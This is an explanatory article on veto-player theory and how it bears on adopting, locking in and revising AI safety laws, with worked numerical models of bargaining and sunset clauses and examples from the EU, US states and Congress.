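# Veto players and AI safety rules: adoption, lock-in and revision

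## What veto players are and which AI rules they decide

A veto player is a person, party or legislative chamber whose agreement a political system needs to change a law. Examples include the US House of Representatives and a small party whose walkout would bring down a coalition government. The standard definition comes from Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). Political scientists at the time mostly sorted countries into pairs of categories (presidential or parliamentary, one chamber or two), and Tsebelis wanted to compare all countries by one measure, their ability to change policy. He argued that this ability shrinks as the number of veto players grows, as their views move apart, and as the members of each player think more alike.

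Veto players matter for AI safety rules because governments have begun to write laws for the most capable AI systems while evidence about their dangers is still emerging. A country with many veto players might struggle both to pass such a law and to change it later, when people know more.

### Five terms

Suppose three siblings inherit a holiday house and agree that nothing about it changes unless all three sign. Each sibling is a veto player. The house stands empty between family visits. This is the status quo, the rule (or absence of a rule) in force when somebody proposes a change. If two siblings want to rent the house out in summer and the third refuses, it stays empty.

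Suppose the third sibling agrees, and the family applies to the town for a letting license. The application can be rejected at the licensing desk, whoever works there. The desk is a veto point, a stage in the procedure where a proposal can be stopped regardless of who controls that stage.

*Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut 1990) shows why the difference between a veto player and a veto point matters. Immergut asked why doctors in Sweden, France and Switzerland, who all opposed government health insurance, got such different results. Swedish doctors should have done best, because they were scarcer than their colleagues elsewhere (one for every 1,120 inhabitants in 1959, against one for every 710 in Switzerland) and more than 90 percent of them belonged to a single association. Yet they lost most heavily, and in 1969 the government put every hospital doctor on a salary.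 Swiss doctors defeated one national insurance plan after another. Immergut argued that a Swedish cabinet with a majority in both chambers faced no later stage at which opponents could stop it, whereas Swiss opponents could force a referendum. In France, she argued, opponents could block plans in parliament because it lacked stable majorities.

AI companies are in roughly the same position as the doctors Immergut studied. They have no vote on a statute, but they can look for the stage at which a bill is easiest to defeat. Tsebelis allowed that a powerful interest group might count as a veto player in its own field. Immergut's stricter usage is better for AI, because if companies count as veto players, almost any failed bill confirms the theory, since some company will have opposed it.

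The fourth term, pivot, applies where a vote needs more than a bare majority. If a tennis club with ten members needs seven votes to raise its fees, and the members are ranked from most to least supportive, the pivot is the seventh member, whose vote decides whether the increase passes. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel argues that the deciding vote on a bill in the US Congress is usually the one that ends a filibuster (a minority's use of delay to block a vote) or overrides a presidential veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. Ending a filibuster on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so the pivot on a bill that every Democrat supports is the fourth most willing Republican.

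The last term is the reversion point, which is what applies if the players fail to agree. For the siblings, it was the same as the status quo, an empty house. But suppose they had signed a one-year contract with a letting agency, renewable only with all three signatures. The status quo would then be a let house and the reversion point an empty one, so a sibling who dislikes tenants could end the letting by not signing the renewal.

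Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled an official who makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it spending offer, and noted that rejection might lead to last year's budget or to no budget at all. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, compares school budget votes in Oregon before and after a change in what happened when voters said no. Before 1987, a school district that lost its vote often fell back to zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, it kept at least the previous year's spending. The change sharply reduced officials' power to win approval for large budgets, because voters no longer risked losing most of a district's funding by rejecting them.

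The reversion point of a permanent law is the law itself, which stays in force if the veto players can't agree to change it. A law that expires on a set date lapses unless they agree to renew it, so the players who want to keep the rule have to assemble an agreement.

### Institutional and partisan veto players

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) sorts the players by where their power comes from. A constitution creates institutional veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate. Elections and coalition deals create partisan ones, such as the parties in a German or Italian government.

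A chamber that can only delay a bill does not count as a veto player, so Tsebelis treats Britain and Austria as if each had one chamber. A president without a legislative veto, such as the president of France, does not count either. Germany has one institutional veto player for some bills and two for others, because its upper house, the Bundesrat, must consent only to certain kinds of law. The number of partisan veto players can change with the government, without any change to the constitution. Britain had one under single-party governments and two during the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition of 2010 to 2015.

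The partisan count is also the easiest part of the theory to attack. In 1980s Italy, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists together had a parliamentary majority without their three smaller coalition partners. Tsebelis counts all five parties anyway, arguing that ignoring a partner risks its resignation and new coalition talks. Some political scientists dispute this, and they have a point. A party that would accept defeat on an issue rather than leave office has no veto on that issue, and outsiders can rarely tell in advance which parties those are.

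### Who must agree to a new statute

| System | Who must agree | Ways around a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission, which normally has to propose the law; the Council (15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population); the European Parliament (a majority of votes cast at first reading) | None: if Council and Parliament do not approve the same text, there is no law |
| United States (federal) | The House (simple majority); the Senate (60 votes to end debate, then a simple majority); the president | Two-thirds of both chambers can override the president; budget measures escape the 60-vote hurdle |
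| California | The Assembly (41 of 80); the Senate (21 of 40); the governor | Two-thirds of both houses can override the governor; voters can pass a statute by initiative |
| United Kingdom | The House of Commons (simple majority), which in practice means the governing party or parties | The House of Lords can delay most bills but not kill them; royal assent is a formality |
| China | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee (a majority of all members), with the Communist Party leadership settling major bills beforehand | Government agencies can issue binding measures without a statute |

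Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. But according to the Council of the EU's guide *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the Commission decides whether to act on the request. The same rule applies to amending and repealing laws, so a majority of governments and a majority of Parliament cannot by themselves undo an EU law that the Commission wants to keep.

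In the Council, an abstention counts as a vote against, and a blocking minority must include at least four states, according to the Council of the EU's page *Qualified majority*. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population but cannot block a law without a fourth government, while thirteen small states can block one together. Parliament faces a higher threshold at second reading, when rejecting or amending the Council's position takes 361 of the 720 members, not just a majority of those voting, according to the European Parliament's overview *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. Few bills reach second reading, because negotiators usually agree earlier.

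The US Senate is a single institution with more than one veto point. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first on the motion to take it up and then on the bill itself. If the president vetoes the bill and returns it to Congress, it becomes law only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* describes. The 60-vote requirement for ending a filibuster is less secure than the presidential veto because it rests on the Senate's own rules, which a simple majority can effectively override. Greene found Democrats divided over whether to use their new majority that way.

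American states have the same kinds of veto players as the federal government, but without the filibuster. California, New York and Illinois each have two chambers and a governor with a veto. In California, voters can also pass statutes by initiative, and the legislature generally cannot amend those statutes without voters' approval unless the initiative allows it.

Veto players are hardest to identify in China. Formal votes there show little about who could have blocked a rule, and government agencies, not the legislature, issued the country's best-known binding AI rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services.

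### What counts as an AI safety rule

An AI safety rule here means a binding duty on the developers of advanced AI to do at least one of four things: test their models for dangerous capabilities, report incidents, publish a safety plan, or accept outside audits. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, points out that the British government used the word "regulation" for an approach with no legally binding requirements, while the EU used it for a law with financial penalties. Counting each as one rule would make a comparison between countries wrong.

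The definition is narrower than AI law in general. The EU's AI Act, for example, also bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates uses such as software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's page *AI Act*. These rules govern what people do with AI rather than requiring anyone to check whether a powerful model is dangerous.

Most of the laws that do fit are similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compared nine legal and voluntary frameworks for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). All nine call for developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the starting dates of the three state laws below, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier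 AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

In force in December 2026:

- EU AI Act: since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.
- California SB 53: since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days.

Starting in January 2027:

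- New York RAISE Act: developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois SB 315: similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028.

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. The list leaves out failed bills, including California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

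### Adoption, persistence and correction

Whether many veto players make for good or bad AI policy is really three questions, and the answers need not point the same way.

Before any law exists, the status quo is no rule, and any veto player who prefers that can block a rule's adoption.

Once a safety law takes effect, it becomes the status quo, and the procedure that made it hard to pass now makes it hard to remove. In formal models, the winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and the core is the set of policies that no agreement can replace. A rule is locked in when it stays in force even though the same system would not adopt it today. A rule's age alone does not prove lock-in, since SB 53 might stand unchanged in 2036 because Californians still want it.

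Veto players affect how quickly a system can correct a rule, whether by tightening or loosening it. A law might demand expensive tests for a danger that turns out to be small, or miss a danger that nobody had thought of when legislators wrote the law. A rule can also go wrong without anyone changing it, as when a threshold set in computing power starts to catch ordinary models because training has become cheaper. The EU both tightened and loosened its AI Act in a single amendment in July 2026. It added a ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). People who worry mostly about AI risk tend to picture slow correction as a failure to tighten rules, while those who worry about red tape tend to picture a failure to loosen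 them, but the same veto players can cause both. Tsebelis declines to call policy stability good or bad for much the same reason, because its value depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping.

Nobody appears to have tested veto-player theory directly on AI rules. The indirect evidence consists of formal models, statistics about other kinds of legislation, the histories of particular AI laws, and experience with rules that expire or that regulators can update. AI laws are too few and too recent for a statistical test, and a crude comparison based on the number of veto players would count against the theory. The EU, where a law needs the Commission, most of the member governments and Parliament, has a regime that CSIS judges broader than any American state law. Britain, which has one veto player under a single-party government, had no binding requirements in the comparison in *Comparing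 Apples to Oranges*.

This damages Tsebelis's argument less than it seems to, because the argument is about whether governments can change policy, not whether they want to. A government with a single veto player can change policy sharply, but it may leave policy alone because it likes it as it is. Counting laws therefore won't settle the matter without independent evidence of what each veto player wanted.

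## Models of a single decision: how vetoes block new rules and keep old ones

To predict a vote from the veto players' preferences, political scientists usually start by representing possible policies as points on a line. Each player has an ideal point, the policy that player would choose if nobody else had a say. Players are assumed to judge policies by their distance from this point, so a player votes for a proposal that is closer to it than the status quo is. Tsebelis built his theory of veto players on this assumption, and simple arithmetic based on it shows how vetoes both block new rules and protect old ones.

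If the status quo is 0, a player whose ideal point is 4 will accept anything between 0 and 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is. In general, a player whose ideal point is *x* accepts anything between the status quo *q* and 2*x* − *q*.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has no AI safety rule and can adopt one only if all three of its governing parties agree. A rule's strictness is measured from 0 (no rule) to 10. The business party wants a 4, which might be a duty to publish a safety plan. The center party wants a 6, and the safety party wants a 9, which might be a government license for every new model.

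From a status quo of 0, the business party accepts anything below 8. The other two parties would accept any rule on the scale rather than have none. The winset therefore runs from 0 to 8, and the business party alone determines its upper limit.

Which of these policies becomes law depends on the agenda setter, the player who writes the bill and makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the safety party writes the bill, it proposes the strictest rule that the business party will accept, just under 8. The business party votes for a rule almost twice as strict as it wanted because the alternative is no rule. If the business party writes the bill, it proposes a 4, and the bill passes.

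Now suppose the safety party wrote the bill and a rule of about 8 is in force. The business party would be worse off with any tighter rule, and the safety party with any looser one. The same is true of any rule between 4 and 9, so that range is the core.

New evidence can make it possible to change the rule by changing what the parties want. Suppose researchers find that AI is less dangerous than people had feared, and every party's ideal point falls by the same amount. If it falls by half a point, all three parties want a looser rule than before, but the safety party still wants an 8.5 and blocks any loosening. The parties can loosen the rule only if their ideal points fall by more than 1. If researchers instead find that AI is more dangerous, the parties can tighten the rule only if their ideal points rise by more than 4, so that the business party wants more than 8. After a rise of 3,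 the center party would want a 9 and the safety party a 10, but the business party would want a 7 and the rule would stay where it was.

If the business party wrote the first rule, loosening it is harder than tightening it. The rule starts at 4. Any rise in the ideal points lets the parties tighten it, but they can loosen it only if the ideal points fall by more than 5.

| Who writes the first rule | Rule adopted | Fall in every ideal point needed to loosen it | Rise in every ideal point needed to tighten it |
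|---|---|---|---|
| Business party (wants 4) | 4 | More than 5 | Any |
| Center party (wants 6) | 6 | More than 3 | More than 2 |
| Safety party (wants 9) | About 8 | More than 1 | More than 4 |

In every row the two shifts add up to 5, the distance between the business party and the safety party. That distance determines how much the parties' views can change without the rule changing, and whoever writes the first rule determines how much of that room lies in each direction. The strict rule is the easiest to loosen, which may surprise anyone who worries that a strict early law will get stuck. But the loosening would be limited. If every ideal point fell by 2, the safety party would want a 7 and accept nothing below 6.

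An existing rule also affects what can pass next. If the country already had a weak rule at 3, the business party would accept nothing above 5, so the safety party could get only a 5 instead of an 8. For people who want strict regulation, a weak law can be a worse starting point than no law. Who wrote the bill would also matter less, because the business party would propose a 4 and the safety party a 5. Tsebelis makes the general point that an agenda setter gains less from choosing within a smaller winset.

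A country can also be locked into having no rule. Suppose the business party wants a 0. The winset is then empty, and the country goes without a rule even though the other parties want a 6 and a 9. If bad news raised every ideal point by 1, the business party would accept a rule of just under 2 at most, while the others would want a 7 and a 10. Tsebelis makes a similar argument about government budgets. He expects a large number of veto players to preserve whatever a country is used to, which means high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland, whereas many economists expected them to produce deficits.

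Policy drift, a change in a rule's effects while its text stays the same, can also move a rule along the scale. Suppose the rule at 8 has a computing threshold. If training became cheaper and ordinary models crossed the threshold, the rule might drift up to 10, and all three parties would agree to bring it down again. If developers learned to build dangerous models below the threshold, the rule might drift down to 5, and the business party would veto any attempt to move it back up.

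The example leaves out two complications. Parties may think ahead to how hard a rule will be to undo, and a rule may have an expiry date, in which case the parties would compare every renewal with 0.

### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis works mostly with two-dimensional policies. In his 1995 article, legislators choose the size of a defense budget and a social security budget. On a graph with one budget on each axis, the policies each legislator prefers to the status quo fill a circle centered on their ideal point, with the status quo on its edge. If all the legislators must agree, the winset is the area where all their circles overlap.

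Another veto player adds another circle, so the overlap can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow. Tsebelis therefore claims only that an additional veto player never makes change easier, not that it always makes change harder. A small overlap leaves room only for small changes, and the players may not bother with these if passing a law takes time and effort.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the European Community, the EU's forerunner, to illustrate what happens when vetoes disappear. Its governments normally decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. In 1987 the Single European Act brought majority voting into real use in the Council, and the governments became one collective player. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The example is only suggestive, because governments that agreed to give up their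 vetoes presumably also wanted the market.

Moving the parties further apart has the same effect as adding more of them. If the business party in the example wanted a 2 instead of a 4, it would accept nothing above 4, and the strictest rule the safety party could get would be half as strict, even with the same number of parties.

Cohesion is the degree to which the members of a collective player agree with one another. Counterintuitively, a chamber that decides by simple majority is easier to move when it is less cohesive. A proposal needs to please only one of the many possible majorities, and the more the members disagree, the more kinds of proposal can find one.

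Tsebelis measures this spread with a small circle called the yolk. A median line divides the members' ideal points so that neither side contains a majority, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If *d* is the distance from the status quo to the center of the yolk and *r* is the yolk's radius, every policy that a majority could prefer to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of that center. For a single person, *r* is zero, and the result is the ordinary circle of radius *d* around that person's ideal point.

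Tsebelis uses the idea to explain why President Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller changes later passed. In his account, the status quo lay in the middle of a triangle formed by the positions of the president, the House and the Senate. If each had been a single individual, no change would have been possible. Because each chamber contained several possible majorities, small changes could pass but large ones could not.

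The effect of cohesion reverses when a chamber needs more than a simple majority. The deciding member is then some distance from the middle, and that distance grows as members disagree more. Disagreement within the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, therefore makes a law harder to pass.

### The absorption rule

Suppose a fourth party that wants a 5 joins the government in the worked example. The government now has four veto players instead of three, but the winset still ends at 8 and the core still runs from 4 to 9.

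To prove this, suppose the business party and the safety party both prefer a proposal to the status quo. Every party on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the proposal and the status quo prefers the proposal. The business and safety parties are both on that side, so any party between them is too, and it will never veto something that both of them accept. Tsebelis proves the same result for policies with any number of dimensions and calls it the absorption rule, because the outer players absorb the one in between.

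The center party's veto was redundant from the start for the same reason, so only two vetoes in the example ever mattered. A redundant veto player can still affect the outcome by setting the agenda. If the new party wrote the bill, the rule would be a 5.

The effect of a fourth party outside the range depends on which side it is on. A party that wanted a 2 would accept nothing above 4, so the first rule would be half as strict. A party that wanted a 10 would leave the first rule at about 8 but make it harder to loosen, because ideal points would have to fall by more than 2 rather than 1. A party that seems irrelevant when a law is passed can therefore prevent its repeal later.

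Tsebelis therefore counts veto players by listing the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires, replacing an institution with the parties that control it if they form a stable majority, and then removing every player that the others absorb. The last step matters in France, where the president cannot veto laws but can refuse to sign government decrees. When the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign its decrees, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. A president from the majority's own side would normally have signed, so his veto over decrees would have made no difference.

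Simply counting the institutions that must agree to an AI law can therefore mislead, because three that want similar things may agree to a change more easily than two that want different things.

### The gridlock interval in Congress

Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* applies the same reasoning to the United States but replaces parties and chambers with individual members. Magazinnik's MIT course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the order of moves. The median member of the legislature (the one in the middle) proposes a bill or leaves the status quo alone. The filibuster pivot decides whether the bill can come to a vote. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

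Suppose the 100 senators are ranked by how strict an AI law they want, from senator 1 (the least strict) to senator 100. A bill to tighten the law needs 60 votes, so it needs senator 41 as well as the 59 stricter senators. A bill to loosen the law also needs 60 votes, so it needs senator 60. A law between what senator 41 wants and what senator 60 wants therefore can't be changed in either direction. This range is Krehbiel's gridlock interval, the equivalent of the core from 4 to 9.

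The president's veto widens the interval on one side. If the president opposes strict rules and vetoes a bill to tighten them, the bill's supporters need 67 votes and have to win over senator 34, so the interval runs from senator 34 to senator 60. Under a president who wants very strict rules, it runs from senator 41 to senator 67. A presidential election can therefore open a law to change, or protect it from change, even if no senator's views change.

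Magazinnik uses family leave as an example of a veto that preserves the status quo. The median member of Congress wanted a law, but the member whose vote would have completed an override preferred no change. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Bill Clinton signed one in 1993.

From January 2027, Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster of an AI bill. If the president vetoes the bill, they will need eleven to override the veto, along with two-thirds of the House. Krehbiel argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. If a federal AI law did pass, 41 senators could usually stop its repeal.

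Magazinnik concludes that even under gridlock, policy often changes dramatically when it does change, because a status quo far from what members want leaves room for a large move. If senators gradually came to want AI rules over several years without passing any, the eventual law could be a big jump, like the one from 0 to 8.

The model is deliberately simple, with one dimension, no parties and no interest groups, and the median member can propose anything. Its main prediction is that a wider gridlock interval means fewer important laws. Early tests gave this little support, but Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, found that it held for laws on ideological questions.

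### Who counts as a veto player

The results of a veto player analysis depend on who is counted as a player. Ganghof (2003) argues in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that a researcher who is flexible enough about this can nearly always explain an outcome by somebody's veto. His example is a study of pension reform by the political scientist Giuliano Bonoli. The British government should have been able to do as it liked, but it made significant concessions to opponents of its plan, which Bonoli explained by dividing the British executive into separate players. Ganghof points out that ministers may simply have learned that their original plan would do them too much harm.

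Tsebelis expects judges to matter little as veto players in most countries, because the parties that appoint them choose people whose views fall within the parties' own range. Ganghof offers German tax policy as a counterexample. Parties and judges there agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, but parties also had budgets to balance and elections to win, so they kept passing unequal taxes and the Constitutional Court became a crucial veto player. Courts could also become crucial veto players on AI laws if judges and legislators shared a general aim, such as protecting free speech, but disagreed about what it allowed.

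An early application to AI, Belfield's (2020) *Activism by the AI Community*, stretches the concept further by treating the staff of AI companies as a third veto player, beside management and the US government, over whether companies work on autonomous weapons. The paper describes how about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and how Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Belfield suggests that the government and managers had thought they were the only two players.

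The idea explains something that a list of institutions would miss, but the staff's power was narrower than a veto over government policy, because they could stop Google from doing the work but couldn't stop the Pentagon from looking for another supplier. US forces used a Maven system from Palantir to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war on Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Belfield's other explanation, that skilled researchers had bargaining power because companies struggled to replace them, seems to fit the case better. It also implies that this power could fade as more people train in the field.

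### What the players want

In the worked example, everyone's ideal point is a known number. In practice, researchers often have to infer what a party wants from its behavior and then use that inference to explain the same behavior, which Ganghof calls a permanent threat of circularity. Surveys in which experts place parties on a left–right scale avoid this problem, but researchers can learn little from them about what a party wants on a narrow question such as corporate tax rates, and presumably even less about audits of AI models. Ganghof doubts that such data could ever refute the theory, because researchers would probably blame the data for a failed test.

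A deeper problem is that parties usually care about a policy for its results rather than for its own sake, and evidence can change their beliefs about those results. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, countries with one veto player cut their own rates by more than countries with several. Tsebelis took this as support for his theory, and noted that Labor governments in Australia and New Zealand cut taxes about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Ganghof argues that left-wing parties cut taxes on companies and high earners because finance ministers came to believe that high rates no longer worked. If that belief was strong enough to overcome differences between left and right across countries, it should also have brought the veto players within each country closer together, and their number would hardly have mattered.

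This objection applies especially to AI rules, because what a party wants depends so much on how dangerous it thinks AI is. A shocking accident might make every party want the same thing, and the vetoes would then stop mattering. It might also push the parties further apart, since Ganghof suggests that players interpret evidence in ways that favor conclusions they already prefer. In the worked example, an accident could persuade the center party and the safety party to want a 10, but the rule would still stay at 8 if the business party explained the accident away. To tighten a rule, evidence has to convince the least willing veto player, and raising average concern is not enough.

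Parties also want to win elections. If the business party is in opposition but controls an upper chamber with a veto, and expects voters to reward the government for any law that passes, it may demand more than a small improvement on the status quo. Ganghof expresses this as a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point at which a player will accept a new policy, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. The ratio is 1 in Tsebelis's theory. If the business party's ratio were a half, it would accept nothing above 6, and the safety party would get a 6 instead of an 8. A small coalition partner keen to stay in office might have a ratio above 1 and vote for a rule it likes less than having none. Two systems whose parties have identical policy views can therefore pass different rules, depending on whether the reluctant party is in government.

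### Trades across issues

The models treat each policy area separately, yet politicians bargain over many things at once. The business party might accept a 9 on AI safety in return for faster permits for data centers. Tsebelis does not deny that such deals happen, but he leaves them out because allowing them would make almost any outcome acceptable to everyone and systematic analysis impossible.

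Tsebelis assumes that players give every dimension of policy equal weight and make no side payments. These assumptions are reasonable for a theorist but awkward for anyone forecasting a particular law. Ganghof notes that without them, even a large number of veto players could easily agree, as long as they cared about different things. An empty winset on AI safety therefore shows that the players cannot agree on that issue alone, but they might still agree on a deal that includes other issues.

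Trades are more likely to get a rule passed when some veto players care little about AI, since they give up little by compromising on it. Trades are harder when AI is the issue everyone cares about most, because each player then wants the others to give way on it. Trading can also block a rule that would otherwise pass. A party that likes an AI bill may still withhold its vote to extract a concession on taxes, and if the other parties refuse, the bill fails even though all of them prefer it to the status quo.

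## Models of repeated decisions: bargaining over a rule that will be hard to undo

In the previous section, the parties voted as if each decision were the last one. But a permanent law becomes the status quo for the next vote, so a party deciding on an AI rule this year has reason to ask whether it could get rid of the rule later if the evidence changed. It may therefore veto a rule it currently likes.

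### A rule that both parties want and one refuses

Suppose that adopting or repealing a rule requires the agreement of two parties, the skeptics and the enthusiasts. Compared with having none, the rule is worth 2 to the skeptics today and 11 to the enthusiasts. Tomorrow, new evidence is equally likely to change nothing or to reveal drawbacks that lower the rule's value to each party by 10. In the second case, the skeptics would lose 8 by keeping the rule, but the enthusiasts would still gain 1 and would veto its repeal.

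To the skeptics, a permanent rule is worth 2 today plus an average of −3 tomorrow, or −1 in total. If they refuse it, they get nothing today but can still agree to a rule tomorrow if the evidence is favorable, which is worth 1 on average. So they refuse, although both parties would gain from having the rule today.

Now suppose the rule expires after one period unless both parties renew it. The skeptics gain 2 today, gain another 2 tomorrow if the evidence is favorable, and let the rule lapse if it isn't. Their expected gain is 3, so the rule passes.

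The enthusiasts prefer a permanent rule, which is worth 17 to them, to an expiring one, which is worth 16.5. But if they insist on permanence, the skeptics refuse and the enthusiasts get 5.5, which is 11 less than they would get from the expiring rule.

Uncertainty alone does not cause the refusal. If bad news also turned the enthusiasts against the rule, they would agree to repeal it, so the skeptics could safely accept it. The skeptics would also accept a permanent rule if the chance of bad news were below one in four. In *Democratic decision making in a changing world*, Loeper gives an example from taxation. Conservatives who agree that a fiscal crisis calls for higher taxes may still veto the increase, because they expect progressives to veto a tax cut once the crisis is over.

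### Voting against a rule you like

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study this problem when the votes never end. Two players choose between two policies in every period, and the policy in force stays unless both vote to replace it. Each player's preferences shift with circumstances. Either player may prefer either policy at a given moment, but the same player always leans further toward a particular policy than the other does.

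Dziuda and Loeper (2011) give a numerical example in a draft of the article. If the two policies are an AI rule and no rule, both players prefer the rule on average, one strongly and the other slightly. Their preferences conflict in 34 percent of periods, but they vote on opposite sides in 77 percent. The player with the weaker average preference often votes against the rule at times when it would like to have it, because the status quo matters only when the players disagree, and whenever they disagree, that player is the one who wants no rule. For the same reason, the player with the stronger average preference defends the rule even at times when it would be better off without it.

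The two biases reinforce each other. If one player votes more stubbornly, disagreements become more common and the status quo lasts longer, which gives the other player more reason to do the same. The 2016 article finds that players who care enough about the future can end up never agreeing on anything, even if their preferences are almost identical.

The distortion disappears if each vote starts from a status quo that doesn't depend on the previous vote. An automatic sunset clause on every law would ensure this, so Dziuda and Loeper favor such clauses in their draft. The argument is weaker for clauses that legislators add one law at a time, because the players may fight over whether to add them. The distortion also disappears if a single player can both adopt and repeal the policy.

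In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), Dziuda and Loeper extend the analysis to legislatures that need more than a simple majority. In the Senate example from the last section, a stricter AI law needs the vote of senator 41 and a looser one needs the vote of senator 60. If senator 41 helps pass a stricter law, senator 60 can then block its repeal, so a farsighted senator 41 may vote no. This effect is stronger when the rules require more consensus, when circumstances change faster, and when legislators expect their successors to be more polarized. Dziuda and Loeper conclude that earlier work underestimates how much checks and balances slow policy down. If they are right, the range of AI laws that Congress cannot change is wider than Krehbiel's gridlock interval.

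Dziuda and Loeper's draft also shows that protecting a law from repeal can make it less likely to be adopted. In one example, three players choose between policies A and B, and a simple majority can switch between them in either direction. Policy A is in force 69 percent of the time. Dziuda and Loeper then change the procedure so that a majority can still adopt B but only a unanimous vote can remove it. If the players voted without thinking ahead, A's share would fall to 55 percent. But they do think ahead, and the majority almost never adopts B because it might not be able to remove it later. A's share therefore rises to 99.96 percent.

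### Permanent, yearly and conditional rules

Bowen, Chen and Eraslan showed in 2014 that permanence can also have advantages. When circumstances are stable, a permanent spending program can be better for both parties than one they must renew every year, because a change of government does less damage to it. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) study changing circumstances in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*. In their model, two parties bargain over spending on a public good. In each period, one party is chosen at random to make a proposal, which the other can veto.

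If all spending expires every year, its level depends on who makes the proposal. Similarly, in the last section's example, the business party would get a 4 and the safety party almost an 8. A yearly AI law could swing between these levels as the parties took turns writing it. If each party minds large departures from its preferred level more than small ones, both would prefer a steady 6. The skeptics' expiring rule did not have this drawback only because it had just one possible level of strictness.

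If all spending is permanent, the parties may be stuck with an old level after both have changed their minds. They may also distort today's decision to improve their bargaining position tomorrow. Suppose one party wants a spending level of 4 today and 2 tomorrow, while the other wants 6 today and 8 tomorrow. Bowen and colleagues show that the parties can then settle on a level below 4 or above 6 today, although both would prefer something in between for today.

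Bowen and colleagues' remedy is to let the parties decide separately about today and the future. If both parties expect to want less next year, they can set a permanent program at next year's level and add a temporary supplement for this year. With more periods, the program needs several parts with different expiry dates. This works when the parties can predict how their wishes will change. If the changes are random, they need a rule that specifies a level for every state of the world. Bowen and colleagues prove that whoever makes the first proposal will choose an efficient rule of this kind, and that nobody will later propose a change that the other party would accept.

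Unemployment insurance in the United States already works something like this, paying benefits for longer when certain unemployment indicators cross a threshold. An AI law could similarly require stricter tests once models showed a particular dangerous ability. But both parties must be able to verify the trigger, and Bowen and colleagues note that influences such as the mood of the electorate may be impossible to write into a rule. The same might be true of the risk from AI. Legislators can use a measurable stand-in such as computing power, but that exposes the rule to policy drift.

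### Choosing a worse rule because it is easier to repeal

In *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why governments often regulate in ways that economists consider wasteful, such as imposing technology standards on polluters instead of taxing pollution. In their model, a wasteful rule can pass where a better one fails because everyone expects the wasteful rule to be easier to remove.

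Suppose the skeptics and the enthusiasts could adopt a clumsy permanent rule, with so much paperwork that in every period it is worth 0.5 less to the skeptics and 2 less to the enthusiasts than the original rule. If bad news came, the enthusiasts would lose 1 by keeping the clumsy rule, so they would no longer defend it. The skeptics would propose repeal if they were the agenda setter, and the enthusiasts would propose the original rule. Either proposal would pass, because both parties would prefer it to the clumsy rule. If the skeptics expect to be the agenda setter three times out of four, the clumsy rule is worth 1.5 to them, which is more than they get by refusing.

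| Decision today | Value to the skeptics | Value to the enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 5.5 |
| Permanent rule | −1 | 17 |
| Rule that expires after one period | 3 | 16.5 |
| Clumsy permanent rule | 1.5 | 14.6 |

Both parties do better with the clumsy rule than with none. But if each party were equally likely to write the next bill, the clumsy rule would be worth only 0.5 to the skeptics, and they would refuse it.

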